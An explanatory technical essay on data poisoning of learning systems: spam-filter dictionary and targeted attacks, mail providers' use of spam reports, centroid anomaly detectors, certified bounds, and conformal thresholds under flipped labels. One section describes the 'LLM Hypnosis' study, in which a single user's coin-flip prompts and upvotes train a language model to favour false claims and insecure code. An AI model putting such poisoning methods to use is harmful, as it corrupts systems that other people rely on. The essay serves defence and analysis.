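In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that contain a whole English dictionary, 98,568 words in one version. The victim correctly labels them spam, and at the next retraining almost every English word looks more suspicious. If the filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, a word that appears in one spam message and ten legitimate ones has a score of 1/11, or 0.09, before the small adjustment. After 101 attack messages, the word has appeared in 102 spam messages and its score is 0.91. A more common word, found in 20 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones, also starts at 0.09 but rises only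 to 0.37. The attack affects less common words more because they have fewer honest examples to offset the attack messages.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. Their most effective practical version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, because these included slang and misspellings that dictionaries leave out. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Counting messages understates the attacker's effort, because each one was very long. At 2% of the training set, the attack messages contained more than six times as much text as the whole original set. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter attack would probably be harder to detect.

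The attacker wants the victim to see more spam, either by giving up on the filter or by constantly searching the spam folder for lost mail. This is a noise attack, but checking who is labelling won't reveal it, because the labellers are labelling mail as they should.

A narrower version of the attack targets one expected message. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam containing its competitors' names and products, so that the customer misses their offers. In a test on 20 randomly chosen messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target message changed the filter's classification of 60% of them. The attack used 300 messages against an inbox of 5,000.

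### Retuning the thresholds on poisoned data

Nelson and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by moving the thresholds. They reasoned that the dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. If all scores shift together, the messages keep their order, and well-placed new thresholds should separate the two groups again. Their procedure had four steps.

1. Split the full training set, attack messages included, into two halves.
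2. Train a filter on one half.
3. Use that filter to score every message in the other half.
4. Choose both thresholds from those scores and the messages' labels.

For the last step they defined, for any candidate threshold *t*,

g(t) = S(t) / [S(t) + H(t)],

where S(t) is the number of spam messages that score below *t* and H(t) is the number of legitimate messages that score above it. Both are messages on the wrong side of *t*, and g is the fraction of them that are spam. It is near 0 when *t* is low and near 1 when *t* is high. The lower threshold goes where g is 0.05, for example where ten spam messages fall below it and 190 legitimate ones above. The upper threshold goes where g is 0.95. A second version used 0.10 and 0.90, which makes the "unsure" band narrower.

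At every attack strength, the filter with the new thresholds marked no legitimate messages as spam and only a moderate number as unsure. However, it also marked almost all of the spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the training set.

The scores had shifted by different amounts. Spam that already scored near 1 had little room to rise, while legitimate messages had plenty, so the two groups probably ended up overlapping at the top of the scale. An upper threshold set above the scores of the legitimate mail was then above those of nearly all the spam too, because no threshold can separate messages that the scores no longer put in the right order.

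Retuning stopped the filter from acting on legitimate mail, but afterwards it hardly acted on spam either. In a mail program that leaves unsure messages in the inbox, the user would see nearly all of the spam. A batch tuner that holds false alarms to a fixed rate would fail in much the same way if the scores it used were poisoned.

### Testing each message for harm

The other defence, which Nelson and colleagues called Reject On Negative Impact, removes harmful messages before the filter trains on them. For each incoming message, they drew a random training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from the existing mail. They trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, and compared how many of the 50 each filter got wrong. They did this for five separate draws and rejected the message if it added many errors on average.

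The test works because the training sets are tiny. One extra message makes up nearly 5% of a training set of 21, so its effect shows clearly, whereas the effect of one message among 10,000 would be too small to notice.

Nelson and colleagues tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, repeating each variant 15 times. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a cut-off between the two figures caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. The gap is not wide, though, and they describe the experiment as small and initial, so a larger and more varied mailbox might close it.

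The test failed completely against the targeted attack. A message stuffed with a competitor's name harms the filtering of one future email, and none of the 50 validation messages resembles that email, so the measured harm is no greater than that of ordinary spam. A false label on a single message is also likely to escape detection, because it mainly affects similar messages. The test also depends on the existing mail being mostly clean, because both filters in each comparison learn from it.

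### How mail providers weigh reports now

User reports remain central to mail filtering, and providers combine them with other evidence. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, called user feedback "key" to filtering, which also uses the sender's internet address, its domain and whether it has authenticated its mail. In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned Google against filtering Republican emails in a partisan way. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), a Google spokesperson replied that the filters use objective signals, such as whether people mark an email as spam or whether an advertising agency sends a lot of mail that people often mark as spam, and apply them equally to all senders.

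That answer addresses whether Google favours a party, but not whether a party's opponents could organise to report its mail as spam. Ferguson's letter did not allege such a campaign, but a filter that treats every sender alike will still be influenced by one unless something else discounts the reports.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* gives some of the spam-rate thresholds for bulk senders, defined as those that send close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google calculates each sender's user-reported spam rate daily and tells senders to stay below 0.1% and never reach 0.3%. Rates above 0.1% already reduce a sender's chance of reaching the inbox, and rates of 0.3% or more reduce it further. Since June 2024, a bulk sender above 0.3% has also lost access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive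 days.

In Google's list of penalties, a sender with a high spam rate loses delivery support, while authentication failures can lead to outright rejection, which Google began to enforce more strictly in November 2025. But spam reports alone are enough to reduce delivery, and the number needed can be small. If Google computes the rate over all messages sent, a sender of 5,000 messages a day reaches 0.1% with five reports and 0.3% with 15, while a sender of a million a day needs 3,000 reports to reach 0.3%. A rival who signed up 15 accounts to a small company's newsletter and reported it as spam might therefore do real harm, unless Google discounts the reports. Google's FAQ does not explain how it screens them.

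Small senders may also find it harder to notice such a campaign. Google's compliance dashboard shows senders their spam rate, among other data, but it may omit some data on days when a sender's volume is low, to protect users' privacy, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*.

Google has also added an automated check on users' reports. In December 2024, it wrote in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam was blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Google gave no error rates for the model. Such a review could catch a false "not spam" vote on an obvious scam. It is less useful for newsletters and campaign mail, because Taylor and colleagues define spam as anything the user does not want, and a model cannot tell from the text whether a particular subscriber wanted a newsletter.

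Microsoft considers complaints and engagement but also polls its own group of trusted users, according to Adobe's *Microsoft (Hotmail, Outlook, Windows Live, etc.)*, a guide for companies that send marketing mail. An attacker can't join that group by clicking often, so the poll provides the kind of independent labels the approver needs in the worked example. This protection depends on how Microsoft selects the group and on attackers not taking over its members' accounts.

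Microsoft's *Services for Senders and ISPs* describes a free programme that returns to enrolled senders the full text of any message that Outlook.com users mark as junk or phishing. Honest senders use it to clean their mailing lists. A spammer who enrolled would also learn which messages people had complained about. Bursztein advises services to limit and delay this kind of information.

### Votes that train a language model

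Language model providers may face the same problem, since some train on users' upvotes and downvotes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change what a model claims to be true. They studied preference training, which adjusts the model itself so that answers people liked become more probable. This involves no threshold, so their numbers do not apply to the tuners described above.

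The attacker chooses the question and the vote, but the model writes the answer. The attacker therefore asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists. When the model gives the false answer, the attacker upvotes it. The coin flip is needed because the model has to give the false answer sometimes, so that the attacker can upvote it, but not always, so that the upvotes can still make it more frequent.

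Hillel and colleagues simulated this with 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, mainly with KTO, a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. They then asked it about the same subjects without the coin flip, using both open questions and choices between a true and a false statement.

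| Subject of the false votes | Chose the false or insecure option | Gave it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, before training | 5% | not reported |
| Invented animal, coin flip alone | 51% | little or no effect |
| Invented animal, coin flip plus the question | 65% | little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

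The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the attack, just as precision and recall did not reveal the attack at Kaspersky.

The effect was much weaker in open answers than in multiple choice. For the invented animal and the false news, the model went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce, and Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model could already write it and only had to be trained to favor it. With DPO, another training method, which learns from pairs of answers, they report figures of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers.

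Their model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when only 100 poisoned examples about financial news were included among 10,000 ordinary ones. By contrast, colluders who supplied 1% of the labels in the worked example would have had almost no effect, because every honest label counted towards the same total. Hillel and colleagues think that ordinary feedback on other subjects does not counteract the false votes, however much of it is added. Rare words in SpamBayes are similarly vulnerable because few honest messages contain them.

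A minimum label count would therefore do little to protect a model trained this way. Bursztein's limit on each user's contribution looks more useful, because it could easily cap 100 votes on one subject from one account, and the attacker would then have to spread them over many accounts. Hillel and colleagues could not test whether commercial providers already set such a limit. They used open models and assembled the attacker's votes with a program, and they told the major providers about the attack.

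## An anomaly detector with limits on how far an attacker can move it

Mail providers limit each user's influence and compare new filters with old ones. These measures come from experience, and operators can't tell from them how much damage a patient attacker could still do. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker can move a very simple detector that learns from network traffic, and which limits stop the attacker permanently. This is early theory about a basic method, but the question of how far an attacker can move a system arises whenever the system adjusts itself using data from outsiders.

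### A detector that learns from what it lets through

The detector turns each web server request into a list of numbers, such as the frequency of each three-character sequence in it. It keeps the average of recent requests, called the centre, and scores each new request by its distance from that centre. If the distance exceeds a fixed radius *r*, the detector flags the request. Otherwise it accepts the request and adds it to the average. It has to keep learning because traffic changes with the time of day and with the software people use.

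No one labels the requests by hand. The detector treats any request it doesn't flag as normal, much as a tuner might treat an alert that drew no complaint as a good one. Anyone who can send requests can therefore supply "normal" labels, which is why the analysis also applies to feedback.

The similarity is limited. A person can put a false label on any alert, however high its score, but a request can influence this detector only if it already lies within the radius. The attacker also has to send traffic rather than control accounts. Updates move the centre, which changes the scores, but the threshold *r* stays fixed. In the journal version of the paper, which has the same title, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that operators usually set the radius by hand after inspecting false alarms, and that updating it automatically would let attackers poison the radius too. Their proofs therefore don't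 cover a tuner that moves its own threshold.

Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who knows the algorithm and the position of the centre at all times. The attacker can add requests but cannot change or delete old ones, and wants the detector to accept one particular malicious request that lies outside the radius.

### The best attack, step by step

In the simplest version of the detector, an accepted request *x* moves the centre *c* to

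c′ = c + (x − c)/n,

where *n* is the window size, roughly the number of recent requests that the average reflects. The best attack follows from this formula in a few steps.

1. The detector only learns from *x* if it lies within the radius, so *x* = *c* + *b*, where *b* is no longer than *r*.
2. Putting this into the formula gives *c*′ = *c* + *b*/*n*, so the request moves the centre by *b*/*n*.
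3. Only movement towards the malicious request helps the attacker, and *b* produces the most of it when it points straight at that request and has length *r*.
4. The attacker therefore sends a request at the very edge of the accepted region, on the line towards the target. The centre moves by *r*/*n*, the accepted region moves with it, and the next request can lie slightly further out.

If *D* is the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, then *D* = *i*/*n* after *i* such requests.

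Suppose the detector checks only a request's length. The centre is the average length, 500 bytes, the radius is 100 bytes and the window is 1,000 requests. The attacker wants to send a malicious request of 620 bytes, so the centre has to reach 520. The first poisoned request is 600 bytes long and moves the centre to 500.1, and the second is 600.1 bytes long. After 200 poisoned requests, none of which looked abnormal, the detector accepts the malicious one.

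Moving the detector a long way takes many more requests if it never discards old ones. Each new request then counts for less than the one before, and Kloft and Laskov show that *D* is at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*), where *n* is now the number of requests the detector started with. The attacker therefore needs at least *n*(e^D − 1) requests. That minimum rises only from 200 to about 221 for the 620-byte request, but from 3,000 to about 19,000 for a 900-byte request. However, a detector that never discards old requests also adapts more and more slowly to honest changes, which defeats the purpose of letting it learn.

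They also tried different rules for choosing which old request the detector forgets. Dropping the oldest or a random request gives the attacker the same steady progress on average. Dropping the request most similar to the new one should preserve variety, but in simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned requests. With many measurements per request, this rule was even less secure than the simplest one.

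### Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic

So far the attacker has supplied all the traffic. Suppose instead that each new request comes from the attacker with probability ν and otherwise from honest users, whose requests average out at the original centre. When the centre is *D* radii from where it began, an attacker's request pushes it out by another 1/*n*, and an honest request pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The expected displacement after the next request is

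D′ = D + ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n.

The push always has the same strength, but the pull grows with *D*. They balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, which gives

D = ν / (1 − ν).

This is the number of requests the attacker sends for each honest one. An attacker who sends 15 of every 100 requests can move the centre by an average of at most 15/85 of a radius, or about 0.18, however long the attack lasts. In the invented example, that is 17.6 bytes, so the detector never accepts the 620-byte request.

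The window size affects only how long the attack takes, not the limit on how far the centre moves. With a 5% share, that limit is 5.3 bytes for a window of 1,000 or 10,000. The centre gets within 1% of it after about 4,800 requests in total with the smaller window and about 48,000 with the larger. These are averages, and the centre of a detector with a small window will sometimes move further.

In practice, this cap represents whatever keeps honest traffic plentiful compared with the attacker's, such as a busy site or a limit on requests from each address. The operator can't simply choose it. If a server is busy by day and nearly idle at night, the same attacker may account for a small share of its traffic at noon and a very large share at 3 a.m.

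### Limiting false alarms

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest request, however far the centre has moved, which Kloft and Laskov admit is artificial. In practice, some honest requests on the far side will fall outside the radius. The detector flags them and stops learning from them, so the attacker removes requests that were pulling the centre back.

This can let an attacker move the centre much further. If the honest requests in the invented example are spread evenly between 400 and 600 bytes, an attacker with a 15% share can move the centre by about 46 bytes instead of 17.6. Above a 20% share, the pull is never strong enough to match the push, so the attacker can move the centre as far as they like.

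The remedy is a cap α on the false alarm rate. When the rate rises above α, the operator restores an earlier, safe centre and switches off learning for a while. Under this rule, the expected displacement is at most

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

| Highest false alarm rate tolerated | Maximum displacement, attacker with 5% of traffic | Maximum displacement, attacker with 15% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
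| 0% | 0.053 radii | 0.176 radii |
| 0.5% | 0.058 radii | 0.182 radii |
| 2.5% | 0.080 radii | 0.207 radii |

The formula gives an upper bound, and the real limit may be lower. If honest requests are spread evenly from 400 to 600 bytes, moving the centre by one byte puts 0.5% of them outside the radius, so a 0.5% cap on false alarms would stop the attacker there, whatever their share of the traffic. But if all honest requests were between 450 and 550 bytes long, the centre could move 50 bytes before the first false alarm. The cap works best when honest traffic reaches close to the edge of the accepted region.

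To enforce this cap, the operator has to know the false alarm rate, so somebody must decide which flagged requests were harmless. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new traffic for a day or so, until there is enough for a confident estimate, before the detector learns from it. If the estimate relies on people's labels, colluders could mark false alarms as real attacks to keep the measured rate low. They could also mark real attacks as false alarms to inflate the rate, so that the detector stops learning.

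The proofs also assume that the distribution of honest traffic doesn't change. The detector learns only because honest traffic does change, so the guarantee is weakest when learning is needed. For example, a website redesign could raise the false alarm rate overnight, and the operator would then switch off learning before the detector had adapted to the new traffic.

### Tests on web traffic and real exploits

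Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 harmless web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute, and 69 attacks of 20 kinds generated with Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing. They gave the attacks the usual attributes of harmless requests, so that they differed only in their malicious content.

When the attacker controlled all the traffic, the detector was easy to defeat. With a window of 250 requests and a radius set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the window, or about 88 requests. When a new request arrived, this version dropped the old request most similar to it, and the centre moved about half as fast as the theory predicts for the simplest rule.

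They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need for each kind of attack. An attack that lies *D* radii outside the boundary needs a share of at least *D*/(1 + *D*). The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside, so the required shares ran from 5.5% to 15.2%. For 15 of the 20 kinds, the attacker would need between 13% and 15%.

Kloft and Laskov thought that generating so much traffic would be impractical at a highly visible site. At a site with a million honest requests a day, the attacker would have to send about 179,000 more every day until the centre had moved far enough for the detector to accept the attack furthest outside its boundary. On a server with 1,000 honest requests a day, the attacker would have to send only 179 a day.

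They also simulated that attack, which targets Microsoft's web server software. The theory predicts that the attacker needs to control 15.2% of the traffic. In the simulation, an attacker with 14% failed and one with 16% succeeded, so the prediction was accurate for this data.

The test of the false alarm cap is less convincing. The researchers chose a cap of 0.5% because small poisoning attacks did not push the rate above it, and an operator would not want to be disturbed by attacks that would fail anyway. But they measured the rate on 500 requests, where 0.5% is two or three requests. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from 0.3% or 0.8% would take a much larger sample.

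### Limits on speed and limits on distance

Each request moves the centre only slightly, just as the invented tuner moves its threshold by only 0.02 a week, and a longer window makes each move smaller still. Neither limit stops a patient attacker who controls enough of the input, because the accepted region moves with the centre and the next small step starts from the new position. The cap on the attacker's share limits the total distance because honest requests keep pulling the centre towards a point the attacker cannot change. The cap on false alarms also limits it because the operator goes back to a safe centre once too many honest requests fall outside the accepted region.

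A limit on each contribution can also limit the total, if the operator measures it from a fixed point. A proof in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) illustrates this with a model that estimates a single number from a series of tasks. After each task, the new estimate is

w′ = (1 − k)·(new data) + k·w,

where *k*, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the model holds on to its old estimate *w*. The attacker may corrupt every task but can shift the new data by at most Δ from its honest value. The expected error *m* then changes to *km* + (1 − *k*)Δ, and it moves towards Δ but never past it if the model starts with no error.

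If *k* is 0.9, the error reaches 65% of Δ after ten tasks and 99% after 44. If *k* is 0.99, reaching 99% takes 458 tasks. Making the model more cautious therefore delays the damage but doesn't reduce its final size, which depends only on Δ even when the attacker corrupts every task. In the centroid detector, an attacker who controls all the traffic can move the centre without limit, because the detector measures each request from the current centre, which the attacker has already moved.

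The rule in the worked example that kept the threshold within 0.05 of its starting value also measures change from a fixed point, so it limits total drift.

### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Most proofs about poisoning assume that the attacker corrupts part of a dataset once, before training begins. When a system keeps learning from feedback, the attacker can watch the effect of each false label and choose the next one accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) proved limits, which they call certificates, on the damage that such an attacker can do.

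In this set-up, a model updates its settings θ after every item it receives. Each item has a fixed probability ε of coming from the attacker, who knows the model's whole history and can choose any item from a permitted set. The harm done by a model with settings θ is ℓ(θ), for example its error rate on some group of items.

Checking every possible sequence of attacks would be impossible, so the proof gets round it by assigning a number λ(θ) to every setting the model could have. For each setting and each item the attacker could send, it adds the current harm to the expected change in λ at the next update. The largest such sum is

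B = max over θ and z of { ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) },

where *z* is the attacker's item and θ′ is the model's next setting. Over a long run, the changes in λ add up to the difference between its last and first values. As long as λ stays within bounds, that difference becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps, so the average harm cannot exceed *B*. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, and the researchers search for one that makes *B* small.

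Their simplest example is a running average, much like the centroid detector, but the attacker's items must lie within a fixed distance of the true average. An attacker who supplies 15% of the items and pushes steadily then moves the estimate by 15% of that distance. An attacker who supplied every item could move it by at most the full distance.

Bose and colleagues also calculated certificates for simple classifiers that separate two kinds of image, with 1% to 5% of the training items poisoned. They ran three kinds of attack, one of which only flipped labels, and none did more harm than the certified limit. In another test, they trained a simple model on HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings of AI answers, to predict how helpful or correct people will find an answer. The model was much more exposed to attack under some choices of how fast it learned and how strongly training kept its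 parameters small, and they could identify the risky choices from the certificates.

These guarantees assume that the attacker's share is fixed and that the attacker's items come from a known set. They limit average harm over a long period, so harm could still be high in a given week. The calculation also needs the distribution of honest data, which an operator rarely has in advance. The researchers instead chose the settings on similar tasks, such as telling apart other pairs of handwritten digits, and hoped that the settings would carry over.

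ServiceNow, a software company that employs one of the researchers, writes in a blog post about the work, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, that the framework can protect the reward models used to train AI systems on human feedback. The published tests support this only for a model that adds up weighted features. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning systems to future work.

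### Detectors that corrupt their own reference data

A detector that learns from its own decisions can also go wrong without an attacker. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studies detectors that look for outliers, meaning inputs unlike those a system was built for. Some keep a bank of suspected outliers and add a fixed fraction of each new batch to it, choosing the items that look most unusual. They score later items partly by how closely they resemble those in the bank.

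If a batch contains no outliers, the detector still has to add something, so it adds normal items. Similar normal items then look more suspicious, and the detector becomes more likely to add them too. If ρ is the share of the bank that doesn't belong there, the expected share of wrong items among new additions is roughly

q = a + bρ.

The term *a* is the error rate when the bank is clean, and *b* measures how strongly old mistakes cause new ones. If *b* is below 1, the bank settles at ρ = *a*/(1 − *b*), or fills entirely with wrong items if that value is 1 or more. If *b* is 1 or more, the bank fills entirely with wrong items for any *a* above zero. Balachandran compares *b* to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

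The preprint reports tests on 96 combinations of models and data, covering images, text and documents. Across 4.3 million additions, *b* averaged 0.947 and *a* averaged 0.048, which predicts a bank about 91% wrong. When outliers made up 1% of the items and arrived in bursts, the banks were typically at least 90% wrong within a few batches. The detectors also became worse at ranking outliers above normal items than before they started learning.

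Splitting the figures by how common outliers are shows two different causes that the averages hide. The last column gives the formula's result for the measured values.

| Outliers among incoming items | *a* | *b* | Predicted share of wrong items in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When outliers are rare, earlier mistakes hardly affect later ones. The detector must add a quota of items from every batch, and most batches contain few or no outliers, so the bank fills with normal items. Real attacks are rare in security monitoring, so a detector with such a quota would probably have the same problem there, although the preprint includes no tests on security data.

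Balachandran describes the proposed repair as a continuation of Kloft and Laskov's idea of limiting what a detector may learn. The detector compares each candidate only with a frozen reserve of normal items collected before deployment. It admits a candidate only if its score is more extreme than about 99.4% of the reserve's scores. In the tested configuration, the detector admits on average fewer than one wrong item per batch of 64, whatever the bank already contains. Over 4,800 test runs, the share of wrong items never exceeded 11.1%.

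The guarantee also covers an attacker who knows the reserve and the code and can choose every outlier. It requires that honest items still come from the same distribution as the reserve. The gate prevents an attacker from corrupting the detector, but not from evading detection. In one test, the attacker made outliers resemble normal items. The bank stayed clean and the false alarm rate did not rise, but the share of outliers caught fell from 61.5% to 4.1% when each outlier had moved halfway towards its nearest normal item.

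The repaired detector also gains very little from learning. It ranks items by the original frozen score, and Balachandran reports that the protected bank added nothing to detection in the typical case. Most of the safety comes from keeping the bank from influencing anything important.

Freezing everything isn't safe either, because data can drift. Detectors calibrated once on old data for a 10% false alarm rate had a 19.4% rate on newer data. Balachandran proposes resetting the threshold using unlabelled items. This kept false alarms below 10% in every test where the drift was substantial, but it typically caught only about two-thirds of the outliers that a correctly calibrated threshold would have.

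Some of that loss is unavoidable. Suppose more logins than usual start to score just above a company's threshold. Either the employees have changed their habits, or thieves who imitate employees have arrived, and the scores could look identical in both cases. Balachandran proves that any method without labels that keeps false alarms below α in the first case can catch at most a share

α / [π + α(1 − π)]

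of the thieves in the second, where π is their share of all logins. With a false alarm limit of 10% and thieves making up 5% of logins, the maximum is 69%. An operator with reliable labels could keep to the same limit in both cases and catch every thief in the second.

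## Calibrated thresholds when some labels may be flipped

An operator with reliable labels can recompute the threshold whenever the data change. Conformal prediction does this with a guaranteed error rate, for any scoring model and any distribution of its scores. The guarantee depends on correct labels, but the method is simple enough that one can calculate exactly how much a few false labels weaken the guarantee.

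### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Suppose a company has a calibration set of 20 past logins that it knows were harmless, and it wants its break-in detector to raise an alert on at most 10% of harmless logins. With *n* calibration items and a tolerated false alarm rate α, the company takes three steps.

1. Score the *n* items and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Calculate α(*n* + 1) and round it down to a whole number, *m*. Here 0.1 × 21 is 2.1, so *m* is 2.
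3. Raise an alert on a new login only if it scores above the *m*-th highest calibration score, here the second highest.

If the next harmless login comes from the same source as the other 20, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places when all are ranked together. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks first or second, which has a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%. In general the chance is *m*/(*n* + 1), which is never more than α.

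The assumption behind "equally likely" is exchangeability, which means that every order of arrival has the same probability. It fails when the data drift, even if no one has tampered with them. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that scored logins at random would keep its false alarms below 10%, but it would catch fewer than 10% of the attacks.

A strict limit needs many labels. If *n* is smaller than 1/α − 1, then *m* is zero, and only a threshold that never raises an alert keeps the guarantee. The minimum is nine labels for a 10% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

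The company can limit misses in the same way, by calibrating on confirmed attacks and raising an alert on anything that scores at least as high as the *m*-th lowest of them. But confirmed attacks are scarce. The centre that Yang and colleagues studied had 11 successful attacks on record, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee this way would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

Most research on conformal prediction concerns classifiers that choose among several labels. The classifier gives each possible label *y* for an item *x* a score *s*(*x*, *y*) for how well it fits. Calibration collects the scores of the correct labels and takes as the threshold *q* the score that a share α of them fall below. For a new item, the system returns every label that reaches the threshold:

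C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≥ q }.

The probability that this prediction set contains the correct label, called its coverage, is at least 1 − α. If the threshold *q* is 0.3 and a photograph scores 0.6 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", the set is {cat, dog}. Coverage corresponds to the share of attacks that a detector catches, and larger sets correspond to more false alarms.

### How far false labels can move the threshold

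Suppose *k* of the items in the calibration set are there because of false labels. For any number *t*, each false label can change the count of calibration scores above *t* by at most one, so together they change it by at most *k*. The threshold is the point at which the count from the top reaches *m*, so it can move by at most *k* places in the ranking. If the honest scores in descending order are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, then

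s₍ₘ₊ₖ₎ ≤ corrupted threshold ≤ s₍ₘ₋ₖ₎.

Moving the threshold one place in the ranking of *n* harmless logins changes the false alarm rate by 1/*n*. Two false labels can therefore change the rate by up to 10 percentage points when *n* is 20 and 0.2 points when *n* is 1,000.

| Two false labels, 10% limit | 20 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Honest threshold | 2nd highest score | 100th highest score |
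| Expected false alarm rate | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| After the largest push down | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| After the largest push up | attackers choose the threshold | 9.8% |

In the bottom row, the upper limit in the formula disappears when *k* reaches *m*. If attackers get two high-scoring break-ins labelled "false alarm" in a set of 20, those break-ins take the top two places, and the threshold becomes the lower of their two scores. Attackers need roughly a share α of the calibration set to control the threshold completely, so a stricter limit on false alarms lets them do this with fewer flipped labels.

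Pushing the threshold below every honest score is much harder because it takes 19 of the 20 labels. If the company calibrates on confirmed attacks instead, attackers need only two false reports of "missed" low-scoring attacks to lower the threshold as far as they like, but they need 19 labels to raise it without limit.

Suppression doesn't break the guarantee on false alarms, but that guarantee doesn't cover misses. An operator who checks only the false-alarm rate will find it well below the guaranteed limit.

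Collecting more labels helps when the number of false ones is fixed, but not when their share is. If attackers supply a share *c* of the calibration set and all their items score at the top, the false alarm rate on honest items falls to (α − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With a limit α of 10% and a 5% share, that is about 5.3% for any large calibration set. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026), a more general analysis, also finds that the shift in the threshold need not vanish as the data grow when a fixed proportion is corrupt. A threshold set by rank has no critical share below which extra labels defeat the attack, unlike the complaint-share tuner in the worked example.

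### Using the most cautious threshold the labels allow

In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski proposed a threshold that keeps its guarantee when an attacker has flipped some calibration labels. The attacker tries to raise the threshold so that the prediction sets leave out correct labels more often.

An attacker can raise the threshold by picking items whose correct label scored low and giving them a label that the model scores highly. This removes the low scores that were holding the threshold down. Random label errors usually lower the threshold and make the prediction sets larger, because wrong labels tend to score low. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the ordinary method already tolerates random errors. A check for labels that contradict the model would not find the attacker's labels, because they agree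 with it.

The defender doesn't know which labels are false but assumes that there are at most *k* of them. The honest calibration set must then be among all the sets that differ from the received one in *k* labels or fewer. The defender works out which of these would give the lowest threshold, and uses that threshold. In symbols,

q_robust = min over z₁, …, zₙ of Quant(α; { s(xᵢ, zᵢ) }), subject to #{ i : zᵢ ≠ ỹᵢ } ≤ k.

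Here ỹᵢ is the label the defender received for item *i*, zᵢ is the label it might really have had, Quant(α; ·) is the score that a share α of the values fall below, and # counts the items whose label changes. The honest labels are one of the permitted choices, so the minimum is at most the honest threshold. The robust prediction set therefore contains every label in the honest one, and coverage is still at least 1 − α.

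The paper's method assigns a yes-or-no variable to each pair of item and label. Each item must have exactly one label, and at least *n* − *k* items must keep the label they came with. A standard solver finds the exact minimum in a few minutes for calibration sets of the size used in the paper.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a coverage target of 90%.

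| Flipped labels | Ordinary threshold: coverage under attack | Robust threshold: coverage under attack | Robust threshold: average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

On clean data, where nobody is attacking, guarding against two flips makes the average set 15% larger. If no set gains more than one label, about one photograph in five gains one. Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude that robustness to a few flipped labels has almost no downside.

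How well this carries over depends on the number of labels. The reported calibration set size is 100 to 150 items. By the rank argument, one flip among 100 labels should reduce coverage by only about one point, but the measured loss was 2.5 points, so the calibration sets in this test were probably smaller.

With 20 labels, the defence costs far more. Suppose the company calibrates on 20 confirmed attacks, tolerates 10% misses and wants protection against two flips. The honest threshold is the second-lowest score, and the defender has to allow for two attacks that really scored near zero. The robust threshold is then near zero, and the detector raises an alert on practically every login. To avoid this, *m* must be greater than *k*, which requires

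n ≥ (k + 1)/α − 1.

Tolerating two flipped labels requires at least 29 labels, and tolerating three requires at least 39. At those minimum sizes, the robust threshold is the lowest confirmed score. With 1,000 labels, allowing for two flips moves the threshold only from the 100th-lowest score to the 98th.

To choose *k*, the defender must guess how many labels the attacker flipped. If the attacker flipped more than that, the guarantee no longer holds, although each extra flip still moves the threshold by only one rank.

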